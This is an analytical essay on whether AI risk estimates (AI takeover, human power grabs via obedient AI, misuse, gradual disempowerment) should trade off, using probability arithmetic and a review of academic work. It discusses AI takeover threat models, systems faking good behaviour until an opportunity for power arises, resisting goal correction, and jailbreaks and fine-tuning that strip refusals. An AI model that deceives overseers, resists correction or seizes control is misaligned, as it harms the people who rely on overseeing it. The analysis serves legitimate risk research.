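# AI risk beliefs that logic suggests should be negatively correlated

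## What does it mean for one AI worry to displace another?

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) worry about several outcomes. AI systems might seize control from humans, a small group might use obedient AI systems to rule everyone else, or human influence might gradually decline over decades without anyone seizing power. Some of these outcomes partly exclude one another. An AI that reliably obeys its operators is less likely to overthrow them, but more useful to them if they mean harm. A person's risk estimate for one outcome, meaning the probability they assign to it happening by a stated date, should therefore affect their estimate for another. Yet many people seem to rate every AI risk high, or every one low. Climate researchers found a similar pattern in a simpler case in 2019.

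In September of that year, Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger published a survey in *Nature Climate Change* of climate negotiators' and climate scientists' views on geoengineering, which means deliberate intervention in the climate, such as scattering some sunlight before it warms the ground. Future Earth's *How do climate experts think about geoengineering?* (2019) reports that the survey covered 723 people from 153 countries. Experts who expected severe global damage from climate change, and who had little confidence in current efforts to cut emissions, opposed geoengineering more than their less pessimistic colleagues did.

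This seems backwards, as Heninger (2022) pointed out in *Against a General Factor of Doom*. If the damage will be terrible and the main remedy is failing, the case for at least looking at another remedy gets stronger. Dannenberg recalls in *The future of geoengineering* that the two researchers had expected experts to reason this way and were surprised by the data. They found the pattern they had predicted only for damage in the experts' own countries. Experts who expected heavy damage at home were more open to geoengineering.

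One innocent explanation for the global result is that many climate experts fear that talk of geoengineering gives governments an excuse to stop cutting emissions. Wagner and Merk (2019), in *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, suggest that this fear may be the most important reason why research on the subject was taboo for so long. The fear is still common. When *New Scientist* polled 120 contributors to the latest UN climate assessment, 68% named weaker support for emissions cuts among the most serious risks of solar geoengineering, and 80% named unknown consequences, according to SRM360's *Climate Scientists Expect SRM Deployment Attempt This Century* (2025). Someone who already thinks that governments are neglecting emissions cuts has more reason than an optimist to fear giving them a new excuse, and so could consistently expect severe damage, expect policy to fail, and oppose geoengineering.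 But Heninger guessed that the respondents of 2019 had not reasoned this way, and that a general sense of doom coloured all their answers.

### The outcomes and the terms

AI raises the same difficulty in a more complicated form. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, call an AI system aligned, in a narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Writers also use "aligned" for systems that pursue what is good for humanity. An AI could have one property without the other, so "operator alignment" is a more exact name for the first.

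AI takeover means AI systems seizing control from humans against their wishes. The usual argument for expecting it begins with a failure of alignment, in which a system's goals differ from those its designers intended. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so a very capable misaligned system would have a reason to gather both and to stop humans from interfering. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find this argument credible but think establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

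Misuse means deliberately using AI to cause serious harm, for example by launching a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. Power concentration means a person or small group gaining lasting, unaccountable control through AI. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of a longer study posted on the forum LessWrong, describes how that could happen. Even dictators have always needed soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse. AI systems that replace these people could be loyal to one leader, openly or in secret, and a few executives or officials might keep the most capable systems for themselves. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat such a power grab as a form of misuse, but the two are worth separating because a terrorist with a pathogen needs different things from AI than a president with an army of obedient machines.

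*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests largely because they depend on human work and thought, and that this dependence weakens as AI replaces that work. For example, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less need to keep its citizens content than one funded by taxes on their wages. People's loss of influence could become permanent even if nobody seized power and no AI system plotted against anyone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, contrasts them with older accounts in which AI systems seize control quickly.

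*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes three risks from interactions among AI systems: conflict, where systems with different goals fail to cooperate; miscoordination, where systems fail to cooperate despite sharing a goal; and collusion, where systems cooperate although people want them to compete, as in a market. Conflict can occur even if every system is aligned with its operator, since two armies with perfectly obedient AI systems may still go to war.

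Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A fast takeoff lasts weeks or months, and a slow one lasts years or decades. Diffusion is the spread of an existing AI capability into use. Takeoff and diffusion can happen at very different speeds. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that over half of people use AI in some countries, but probably less than a tenth do across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, even though the same systems exist for all of them.

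That report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control) and systemic risks such as the effects on jobs. These categories are sensible, but the report discusses each danger in its own section. A reader who wrote down a probability after each section could easily end up with inconsistent estimates.

### Outcomes, premises and people

"If you fear this, you should fear that less" can mean three different things, and arguments about AI often slide from one to another.

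One worry can displace another in the sense that if the first outcome happens, the second becomes less likely. Suppose a traveller worries that the airline will cancel tomorrow's flight, and also that she will reach the gate too late. She can't miss a cancelled flight, so within her own forecast the two events are as negatively correlated as they can be. The outcomes that worry AI researchers seldom exclude each other so completely. In the comments under *AI-enabled coups*, one reader argued that a human dictator who took over with AI would prevent a takeover by AI, because the coup would end the race that makes AI takeover likely. Another participant partly agreed, and added that if the AI systems handed power back to the person who instructed them, they were probably aligned. A sceptic replied that rival countries would go on racing, and that misaligned systems might keep a human figurehead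 for as long as it was useful. Nobody in the exchange had data, but it shows that how strongly the two outcomes exclude each other depends on details that the words "human takeover" leave open.

The statement can also be about how a person should respond to new information. A gardener who hears that the summer will be wet should worry more about blight, a disease that thrives in damp weather, and less about drought. Both can still happen, since a wet June can precede a dry August, but her estimates move in opposite directions because both depend on rainfall. In the argument of Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, the two estimates depend on alignment. If a powerful AI is misaligned, takeover becomes the main fear. If it is aligned, its operators can rely on it to carry out their plans, including bad ones, which they could not do with a system that ignored their wishes. The two philosophers call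 this a trade-off that depends on context and that researchers have to investigate case by case, not a law of logic. The trade-off also does not determine how high either estimate should be, and a gardener with tender plants, poor drainage and no hose could reasonably have high estimates for both blight and drought.

Lastly, it can be a prediction that people who worry more about one risk will worry less about another, which would appear as a negative correlation across a population. If everyone on an allotment grows tomatoes in the same soil, and they differ only in which weather forecast they trust, those who fear drought most will fear blight least. But if some of the neighbours have paved over their plots, they will fear neither while the tomato growers fear both, and the two worries will be positively correlated across the whole allotment. Every tomato grower would still respond to news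 of rain by raising their estimate of the risk of blight and lowering their estimate of the risk of drought.

Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger compared views across people, and were surprised because they expected the pattern to match how one person's view should change on learning that emissions cuts were failing. The *New Scientist* poll came closer to measuring that change, and a third of respondents said that poor progress on emissions had made them more supportive of geoengineering research. The comparison is loose, because supporting research is a smaller step than supporting geoengineering itself, and only 120 of nearly 800 invited researchers answered. Both results can still be true, since more pessimistic experts may dislike geoengineering more than optimistic ones do, even if bad news moves some experts in both groups towards it.

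### Probability and attention

In debates about AI, "displace" also commonly means that one worry takes limited public attention away from another. In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial was dismissive of the distant danger, but its complaint about attention does not depend on how likely doomsday is. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, quoted the editorial and asked why people should not care about both kinds of risk.

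In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the charge of distraction by showing people accounts of AI as a threat to human existence and then measuring their concerns. The sample was 10,800, according to Hoes's announcement, which *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* reproduces. The accounts raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present harms, and participants still ranked bias, misinformation and job loss above more remote dangers. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), which looks at policy and public debate rather than individuals, also concludes that the charge is largely unsupported, and that attention to immediate harms has in some cases grown alongside talk of extinction.

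An experiment on individuals, however, cannot settle what happens inside institutions. A person can worry more about one risk without worrying less about another, but a regulator that assigns all ten of its staff to one risk has none left for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this reservation about the experiment and leaves open what it implies for funding, expertise and agenda-setting. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can push documented harms out of view.

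Worries can compete for money even when the risks have no effect on each other's probability. An asteroid strike makes a pandemic neither more nor less likely, yet a foundation that pays for telescopes has less left for vaccines. The fear that geoengineering would weaken emissions cuts is likewise a fear about effort, and Wagner and Merk classify it as a form of crowding out. Risks that partly exclude each other, such as a coup by humans and a takeover by AI, don't always compete for money, because the same spending can reduce both. *AI-enabled coups* lists precautions that work against either outcome, including audits for hidden loyalties, monitoring of AI systems, and security against insiders who might tamper with training.

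### Five pairs and a puzzle

In five places, beliefs about AI appear to pull against each other in probability:

- If AI systems reliably do what their operators want, AI takeover becomes less likely, while misuse and power concentration may become more likely.
- If takeoff lasts only weeks and one system pulls far ahead, humans have little time to lose influence gradually, and comparable AI systems have little time to come into conflict.
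- If diffusion is slow, the harms of AI arrive later, but so does defensive adoption, the use of AI to protect against harm, for instance by finding and repairing software flaws.
- If AI learns mostly from human writing, it may absorb human values along with human limits, so that a worry about alien goals and a worry about stalled progress pull in opposite directions.
- If AI systems become skilled at cooperating, they may fight less among themselves and collude more easily against the people who oversee them.

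Heninger made a longer list of nine questions on which a person's overall view of AI might depend, including how soon very capable AI will arrive, how fast takeoff will be, how hard it is to teach an AI values, and how hard it is to govern AI research. If each question has a gloomy and a cheerful answer, there are 512 possible combinations. Only two of these are entirely gloomy or entirely cheerful, but Heninger's impression, offered without good evidence, was that many people's answers are correlated. Some of the answers ought to go together, but people disagree about which. For example, Heninger reads the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as holding that an early arrival makes a fast takeoff less likely, in which case the gloomy answer to either question makes the gloomy answer to the other less likely.

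A person can consistently give high estimates for several AI risks. Someone who does not know whether alignment will be easy can assign a substantial probability to takeover, in case it is hard, and another to a coup, in case it is easy. The two estimates become hard to reconcile when the person is nearly sure of both outcomes. Low estimates for every risk also need an explanation. Someone who thinks takeover is unlikely because AI will obey its operators still needs a separate reason to believe that no operator will tell it to do something terrible.

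## When must two risk estimates move in opposite directions?

Some pairs of estimates are inconsistent whatever the evidence. Suppose someone gives AI takeover a 70% chance by 2100, and a lasting human dictatorship over the whole world a 70% chance by the same date. If they think the two outcomes exclude each other, these estimates are inconsistent because they add up to more than 100%. Estimates of 40% each are consistent, and leave a 20% chance that neither happens.

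A person with the second pair of estimates still sees the two outcomes as strongly negatively correlated. Covariance measures how much two events tend to happen together. It is the probability that both happen minus pq, the product of their separate probabilities, which is how likely both would be if the events were unrelated. Exclusive events never happen together, so their covariance is −pq, or −0.16 when p and q are both 0.4. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations, √(p(1−p)) and √(q(1−q)), gives the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Here that product is 0.24, so the correlation within this one forecast is about −0.67. If the person learned that there would be no takeover, they should raise their estimate of dictatorship from 40% to 67%.

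The effect almost vanishes for small probabilities. Someone who gives two outcomes a 1% chance each and learns that one will not happen should raise the other to 1.01%.

### Why exclusion doesn't prevent bundling

Mutual exclusivity limits the estimates one person can coherently hold, but it hardly limits how estimates correlate across people. Two people can agree that takeover and dictatorship exclude each other, yet one can give each outcome a 1% chance and the other can give each 40%. A survey of many such people would find a strong positive correlation between the two estimates, even though each person's estimates are coherent. This is possible because they disagree about how likely it is that neither outcome happens, which the first person puts at 98% and the second at 20%.

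A survey can remove this freedom by fixing the total. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) asked researchers to suppose that AI had already led to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The 75 respondents then divided 100% among five scenarios and a category for everything else, so anyone who gave more to one had to give less to the others. When parts must sum to a constant, each part must correlate negatively with at least one other, as *Complex thinking and social entrepreneurship* explains in its description of its statistical method.

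The median respondent gave each of the five scenarios between 10% and 12.5%, but every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. So the researchers disagreed strongly about which catastrophe was most likely. We can't tell from their answers whether those who feared one scenario also feared the rest, because the survey told everyone to assume a catastrophe. If takeover and dictatorship were the only two options, someone who thought each had a 1% chance and someone who thought each had a 40% chance would both answer 50% for each.

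### One premise behind two estimates

Estimates can also pull against each other because they depend on the same assumption. Let a be the probability that very capable AI has operator alignment. Let t be the probability of AI takeover if it lacks this property, and s the probability that some person or group uses it to seize power if it has it. To keep the sums simple, assume that aligned AI never takes over on its own account and that misaligned AI is useless for a human coup. Then:

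- risk of AI takeover = (1 − a) × t
- risk of a human seizure of power = a × s

The table works this out for two sets of invented numbers.

| If misaligned, takeover (t) | If aligned, seizure (s) | Chance of alignment (a) | AI takeover | Human seizure | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 50% | 25% | 10% | 35% |
| 50% | 20% | 90% | 5% | 18% | 23% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% | 10% | 25% | 35% |
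| 20% | 50% | 90% | 2% | 45% | 47% |

In the first two rows, good news about alignment lowers the risk of takeover from 25% to 5% and raises the risk of a human seizure of power from 10% to 18%. If only a changes, and t and s are above zero, one estimate must fall when the other rises. Someone who lowers both after hearing the news must also have changed their mind about something else.

The total still falls, from 35% to 23%, because the chance of disaster here is 50% if AI is misaligned and 20% if it is aligned. In the last two rows, aligned AI is more dangerous than misaligned AI, and the same news raises the total from 35% to 47%. Easier alignment therefore lowers the total only if t is greater than s.

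Adding the two probabilities treats the disasters as equally bad, which many people would dispute. The post announcing *AI-enabled coups* suggests that one person taking over the world might be worse than AI doing so, but also considers that a human takeover might be only a tenth as bad. In that case, successful alignment could be very welcome even if it raised the total probability of disaster.

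If a hundred people agree that t is 50% and s is 20%, and differ only about how likely alignment is, each person's estimate for a human seizure of power will equal 20% minus 0.4 times their estimate for takeover. On a graph, their estimates would all lie on one downward-sloping line, so the correlation across people is exactly −1. But within the forecast of the person who puts alignment at 50%, the correlation between the two outcomes is only −0.19, mainly because neither disaster happens in 65% of the futures they imagine. If the hundred people also disagreed about t and s, for instance because some expected far more capable AI than others, the points would scatter and the correlation across people could become positive.

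Typing speed and accuracy, like the worries about blight and drought on the allotment, can be related in opposite ways across people and within one person. Fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but any one typist makes more when hurrying. Naefgen and Gaschler (2022) use this example in *Trade-Off vs. Common Factor*, and recommend testing the same people on many occasions to see whether two abilities trade off. Donzallaz, Stevenson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Disentangling within- and between-subject correlations in cognitive models* that a correlation calculated from a single occasion is a weighted mixture of the correlations across people and within each person. The weights depend on how much of the variation comes from lasting differences between people.

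For AI, the equivalent of many typing sessions would be asking the same forecasters for both estimates before and after news about alignment. If their estimates of AI takeover fell and their estimates of a human coup rose, they would be making the trade-off, even if the most worried forecasters gave the highest estimates of both risks throughout.

### Which disaster comes first

The calculations so far have ignored time. Medical researchers have to account for it, because a patient who dies of a heart attack in March will not die of cancer in June. They call such causes competing risks. *Competing risks and the clinical community* (Koller, Raatz and colleagues, 2011) found that 35 of 50 recent studies in leading medical journals had mishandled or ignored them.

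The usual remedy is to keep two quantities apart. A hazard is the rate at which some cause strikes the people whom nothing has struck yet. The cumulative incidence is the share of everyone, counted from the start, whom that cause has struck by a given date. If the hazards of two causes are constant, at h₁ and h₂, then the cumulative incidence of the second cause by time T is

h₂ / (h₁ + h₂) × (1 − e^(−(h₁ + h₂)T))

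The last bracketed term is the probability that either cause has occurred by then, and the fraction before it is the second cause's share of those cases.

Koller and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary drug trial. Without treatment, the hazard of death is 1 from the disease under study and 0.5 from all other causes. One drug halves the first hazard and doesn't change the second. In the long run, the share of patients who die of other causes rises from a third to a half, because the drug keeps more patients alive long enough to die of them. Another drug lowers the first hazard by 40% and the second by 20%, and the share who eventually die of other causes still rises, to 40%.

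Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the hazard of AI takeover is 4% a year, the hazard of a human seizure of power is 2% a year, and whichever happens first rules out the other. The probability that the human seizure comes first is then 32% over fifty years. If better alignment halved the hazard of takeover and changed nothing else, that probability would rise to 43%. Over five years it would rise only from 8.6% to 9.1%, because a takeover would be unlikely to happen early enough to prevent a human seizure in that period. A forecaster can therefore reasonably treat the two risks as nearly unrelated over five years and as strongly negatively related over fifty. Two people may seem to disagree only because one gave an estimate for 2030 and the other for 2100.

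Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* contains a forecast with the same structure. Alexander considers the point after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them, and gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems to pass it will want to do so. If they don't eliminate humanity, Alexander gives a 30% chance that human potential is permanently curtailed in some other way, such as by a regime with abhorrent values, an engineered pathogen or a nuclear war.

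The 30% applies only to the 80% of futures that escape the first danger, so the overall probability of the second is 24%, and the two add up to 44% rather than 50%. Alexander also thinks the probability of the first danger would be 50% if companies cared about safety only as much as ordinary commercial incentives require. If the 30% stayed the same, the overall probability of the second danger would then fall to 15%, even though dictators and pathogens would threaten a surviving humanity just as much.

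The same effect may explain a puzzling result of the survey by Clarke and colleagues. Since they began working on AI safety or governance, 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for a scenario named after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The researchers suggest that some respondents may have found the scenario just as plausible as before but come to expect another catastrophe to happen first.

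Asking how likely a human coup would be if AI takeover were impossible does not avoid the complication, because the answer depends on what made takeover impossible. Koller and colleagues warn against the medical version of this question for the same reason. A new chemotherapy that ended deaths from lung cancer would leave deaths from other causes unchanged, but if people stopped smoking, deaths from heart disease would fall too. Similarly, AI takeover could be impossible because all AI systems obeyed their operators, which would help anyone planning a coup, or because governments had stopped companies from building powerful systems, which would deprive plotters of their best weapon.

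A forecaster also has to decide whether a second disaster can follow the first. *Estimating disease incidence rates and transition probabilities in elderly patients* contrasts a competing-risks model, in which the first event rules out the rest, with an illness-death model, in which a patient can fall ill and later die. The second model would fit a possibility raised in the discussion under *AI-enabled coups*, that misaligned AI systems keep a human figurehead only for as long as it suits them. One participant was unsure whether to call this a human takeover or an AI takeover. It could count as human if the forecast concerns which kind of takeover comes first, or as both if the forecast concerns whether each kind ever happens. In the latter case, the two probabilities may add up to more than 100%.

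### Exclusion and partial displacement

One outcome partially displaces another if it makes the other less likely without ruling it out. The covariance then lies between −pq and zero, and the two probabilities can add up to more than 100%. Both can be 70%, for example, but then both outcomes must happen in at least 40% of futures, because the estimates add up to 140%. If the outcomes were unrelated, both would happen in 49% of futures. Someone who gives each outcome 70% and believes that each makes the other less likely must therefore expect both in between 40% and 49% of futures. These estimates are coherent, but the person should be able to describe how the two outcomes would happen together or one after the other.

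Most conflicts between AI risks are partial in this way. The premises strictly exclude each other more often than the disasters do. The same takeoff can't last both three weeks and thirty years, but people could gradually lose much of their influence before a fast takeoff began. AI systems could fight each other in one decade and collude against humans in the next. A terrorist could use AI to make a pathogen years before another AI system seized control. AI takeover and human dictatorship come closest to excluding each other, but only if both terms mean lasting control of the whole world. After a coup in one country, AI systems elsewhere could still attempt a takeover.

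Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that takeover and misuse are not mutually exclusive, because alignment comes in degrees. An operator carrying out a long plan needs a system that stays obedient throughout, but a much less reliable system might be enough for a single catastrophic act of misuse. They also describe a worst case in which partial alignment makes catastrophic misuse much more likely while doing little to prevent takeover.

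One danger may sometimes increase the other. A participant in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that someone attempting a coup would have to trust AI systems with the means of seizing power, and could not easily use people to monitor those systems, because most people would oppose the coup. This would give misaligned systems an excellent opportunity to take power themselves. A higher estimate for attempted coups therefore raises the estimate for AI takeover, even though a higher estimate for successful coups may lower it.

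## If AI is easy to align, do misuse and power concentration become more likely?

The arithmetic of the two risks assumed that only obedient AI helps with a coup and that only disobedient AI takes over. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine how far this is true. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a hypothetical system that surpasses humans in virtually every kind of thinking, and they suppose that it pursues goals and is powerful enough to dominate humanity. The argument then runs as follows:

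1. A misaligned AGI has a reason to take control from humans, since power helps with almost any goal.
2. An aligned AGI pursues the goals of its operators.
3. Some operators have thoughtless or malicious goals, and an AGI that can dominate humanity lets them do the same.
4. This abuse of power depends on alignment having succeeded, because nobody can rely on a misaligned AGI to carry out a long plan.

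If all four premises are true, both success and failure at alignment threaten a catastrophe.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung credit the case against aligned AGI to Simon Friederich, who argued in 2023 that people with a near-monopoly on AGI that does what they intend could have far more power than any existing technology gives anyone. He also argued that the danger of misalignment should shrink once engineers learn how to align AGI, while the danger of abuse lasts as long as anyone operates aligned AGI, because a decent operator can turn bad or hand control to a worse one. A forecast for 2100 should therefore give abuse more weight relative to AI takeover than a forecast for 2035.

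Some philosophers doubt the premise about power. Sharadin argued in 2024 that extreme power does not generally serve a goal better than a moderate amount, and that trying to disempower humanity has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the drawbacks would be small for a sufficiently superior AGI, and that many goals, such as "maximize pleasure", have no natural stopping point, unlike "have fun tonight". Another objection is that AGI might not have coherent goals, since training might produce a collection of habits that different situations trigger. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that any system worth calling AGI would be able to plan, and that a planner would recognise that power is useful.

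They do not consider these replies decisive. They accept that an AGI with limited goals, or one that ran on habits, might be misaligned and still pose less risk of takeover. Such an AGI could be safer without being better at doing what its users want, so research on these systems could reduce the risk of takeover without increasing the risk of misuse. But companies may not want to build them, because a system that can't plan is also less useful to honest customers.

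### Aligned with whom?

Friederich's argument seems to follow from defining aligned AGI as AGI that does whatever its operators want, since such a system will do terrible things if its operators want it to. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung show that this depends on the alignment target, their term for the group whose goals the system shares. If the target is the five directors of a company, nothing in the system's goals protects anyone else from the directors. But if the target includes every being whose interests count morally, there is nobody outside it whom the system could harm for the benefit of those inside, so the argument fails. This is why they think the trade-off depends on context.

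People want incompatible things, so a system aligned with everybody needs a rule for settling their disagreements, and whoever writes that rule gains a good deal of power.

It also matters what the system does when its target's goals change. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static alignment, in which the system shares the target's present goals, from dynamic alignment, in which its goals change with the target's. A president might sincerely support free elections when the AI system is trained, then decide four years later to cancel one. A dynamically aligned system would help cancel it, while a statically aligned system would keep the old goals and be no use for the new plan. But the statically aligned system would also keep the old goals if the president had changed course for a good reason, and it would then be misaligned.

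The argument therefore requires a strong kind of operator alignment, in which the system serves a small group, adapts when the group changes its mind and obeys any order from the group. Whether engineers are on the way to producing this depends on their methods.

### What alignment techniques do to the risk of misuse

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a language model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its predictions as a reward signal to adjust the first model. Direct preference optimization does something similar without the second model. In constitutional AI, the feedback comes from a language model instead of people. Companies use RLHF and constitutional AI to make models helpful, honest and harmless, where "harmless" means that the model withholds dangerous answers even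 from users who want them.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that training for helpfulness and honesty makes misuse easier, because a would-be poisoner has little use for a model that gives vague or false answers. Training for harmlessness counteracts this, but they argue that a model without enough training in helpfulness or honesty would be much less dangerous even if nobody had trained it to refuse anything. Bai and colleagues, who invented constitutional AI, acknowledged in 2022 that their method could also make it "easier to train pernicious systems".

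Representation engineering works on a model's internal activity. For example, researchers train a classifier to recognise the pattern of activity that accompanies honesty, then insert that pattern to make the model more honest. They can also make it less honest, or more inclined to seek power. The technique gives whoever uses it fine control over the model, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see that control as the source of the danger.

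How much the danger grows depends on who can use each method. Representation engineering requires access to a model's internals, so for most leading models only the developer can use it, unless someone steals the weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves). RLHF requires less access, because some companies let customers train models further through an online service. Anyone who can type a question can attempt a jailbreak, a request worded to make the model ignore its safety training. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can use all these methods and can also remove the safety training.

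Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung rate research on robustness more favourably. It aims to keep a system's behaviour stable when it receives strange or hostile input, and could end jailbreaks if it succeeded. It doesn't directly enable misuse, because it gives people no new way to steer the system. But a perfectly robust system would be hard to redirect if its designers had given it bad goals. They also see promise in AI control, a set of methods for limiting the damage a system can do even if it is working against its overseers. They add that these methods could use information about who is using which system for what, which would also help against human misuse.

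They conclude that some influential alignment techniques probably do increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, to the extent that the techniques work. They call this speculative, and they examined only a few techniques in a fast-moving field. They don't recommend giving up on alignment, because the reduction in takeover risk could be worth it even if every technique made misuse more likely. They would like more research on what they call worst-case AI safety, meaning ways to prevent takeover that don't also give someone precise control of the system.

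### Do helpfulness and refusal improve together?

If models improved at refusing harmful requests as fast as they improved at following instructions, better alignment might not change the risk of misuse by ordinary users. The evidence that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung collected up to 2025 suggests that refusal may not keep pace. Several studies found that a tiny amount of further training can override a model's safety training. Jailbreaks often exploit a conflict between following instructions and refusing harmful requests, by presenting a dangerous request so that answering it seems helpful. By then, no leading company had managed to prevent misuse of its models, despite extensive efforts.

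The problem was worse for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps and so can be attacked at more points. One of the tests cited is AgentHarm, a 2025 benchmark by Andriushchenko and colleagues that measures how harmful agents can be. Other researchers had shown that existing jailbreaks also work on robots controlled by a language model.

Meanwhile, the models became more useful to criminals. Two earlier studies had asked people to plan a biological attack, using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. By 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported some evidence that their newer models were useful for such work. The rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks in 2026 is consistent with this, although attackers can also choose models that never had strong safeguards.

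These findings show that people can get round refusals, but not whether doing so takes more effort with each new model. Finding out would require testing successive models for both abilities, using attackers with the same skills and the same amount of time. The effort matters because if a jailbreak took a team of experts a month, that would stop most criminals but few governments. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that state actors already try to misuse these systems.

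Customers pay for models that do what they ask, so companies also have a direct commercial reason to improve instruction-following. Bad publicity, regulation and lawsuits give them reasons to improve refusals too, but less immediate ones. And better refusals do little to restrain the company itself, which can remove them with further training.

### Obedience, refusal and the law

The trade-off is sharpest for a system that always obeys its operator, because it can replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. *Liberty by Design*, an essay about automating economies and governments, adds that human employees can also tell the public about abuses, a restraint that disappears once an institution is fully automated.

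AI systems that refused harmful orders would restore some of this resistance. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that an AGI with a firm goal of resisting misuse would mostly succeed, since it would be more capable than the people trying to misuse it. They worry about a halfway result, in which training makes a system controllable enough to carry out people's plans but leaves weaknesses in its resistance to bad ones. They also doubt that people will want an assistant that resists them.

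Refusal also conflicts with corrigibility, another aim of safety research. A corrigible system lets people correct its goals, which is valuable because designers are likely to make mistakes, but it also accepts new goals from anyone who gains control of it. Suppose a developer trains a system never to help cut off a city's electricity. The rule stops an army from using the system to besiege the city, but it also stops engineers from using it to cut power to some areas to prevent a larger blackout. If the rule is easy to train away, the army will remove it, but if it is hard to train away, the engineers can't remove it either.

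A system that followed the law would leave more of these decisions to legislatures and courts. It would refuse to help with a coup, which is illegal almost everywhere, but would do lawful work for operators of any political persuasion. Passing laws about who may use an obedient system is a different approach, which Friederich compares to a police force that puts the leader's wishes above the rules. Other people would have to stop a leader who broke the rules, and they might not be able to. Law-following AI would remove that weakness but make control of the law more valuable. A ruling party that could rewrite the constitution, or choose the judges who interpret it, would gain a system that reliably enforced the law as the party had shaped it. In an existing dictatorship, a law-abiding system might serve the dictator as well as an obedient one would.

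Friederich proposes that liberal democracies, if they allow AGI at all, should aim for "symbiosis", in which AI systems are not aligned with any operator and coexist with people across generations, much as lasting institutions do. This would break the trade-off more thoroughly than refusal or obedience to law, because nobody could order the system to dominate everyone else. But it also requires the most from designers. If they gave the system a slightly wrong idea of human welfare, no operator could overrule it, and the people living under it might reasonably call the result an AI takeover.

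All these protections last only until somebody retrains the system. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung stress that even if an AGI starts out aligned with everyone, people with enough access can use the same alignment techniques to align it with themselves. Designers could try to make its goals very hard to change, but a tendency to preserve its own goals is one of the traits researchers fear most in a misaligned system, because such a system would resist correction. Alternatives to obedience can therefore greatly lower the risk of misuse, but the harder the system's goals are to change, the more important it is that the designers chose the right ones.

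### Which takeover would be worse?

In the previous section's first set of invented numbers, better alignment lowered the risk of AI takeover by 20 percentage points and raised the risk of a human seizure of power by 8. That would be an improvement overall unless a human takeover were more than two and a half times as bad as an AI takeover.

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover. He starts by comparing an average AI system with an average human, and finds current models more patient, honest and unselfish than people. Evolution favoured selfishness and cruelty in humans whenever these were advantageous, and ordinary life also rewards them to some extent. Developers, by contrast, try to reward only good behaviour, and they can watch a model far more closely than a society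 can watch its members.

But an AI system or a person that seizes power is unlikely to be typical, so the average is not what matters. If an AI takes over, its alignment training has evidently failed. The values of future AI systems are also more uncertain than those of humans, most of whom like friendship, games and love. The worst AI values could therefore be much worse than the worst human ones, and a system with such values might be the kind that takes over.

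Davidson accepts that this makes AI takeover look worse, but only moderately. A takeover would mainly show that developers had failed to make the system cooperative and willing to accept correction. They might still have given it fairly good values in other respects.

Selection also counts against humans, because the person most likely to seize the world is probably self-obsessed and ruthless, and may enjoy revenge or cruelty for its own sake. An AI with strange goals would have no such motive. Davidson also gives much weight to competence, since an AI able to take over would have to be extremely capable and would probably avoid enormous blunders, whereas a dictator might stumble into a disastrous exchange of threats. However, a dictator could avoid this by following AI advice. A dictator with secure rule and abundant resources would also have less reason to mistreat people than past dictators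 had.

The most serious reservation is that future systems may be trained differently from current ones. Current models get much of their pleasant character from feedback that rewards helpful, honest and harmless answers. Davidson expects future systems to spend far more of their training on automated tasks, such as writing software, that reward success. This could produce drives to make steady progress, use resources well and avoid anything that isn't strictly necessary. If a system with only these drives took over, it might fill the future with activity that has almost no value to humans. Davidson thinks training on helpful, honest and harmless answers would probably still have some effect.

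The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the premise that a model's good behaviour is a sign of good values. Someone who accepts this premise has reason to think AI takeover less likely and less terrible, and to worry more about the humans in charge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, rejects the premise. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that a system can give the desired answers on an ethics test without having human values, and that behaving well until an opportunity arises is an obvious strategy for any system that wants power.

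### Can anyone control a superintelligence?

MIRI's pessimism also leads to a different view of misuse. The Slate Star Codex blog post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) takes a similar attitude, joking that if Dr. Evil got to use superintelligent AI, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because any usable human control over the first superintelligence would be more than we have a right to expect.

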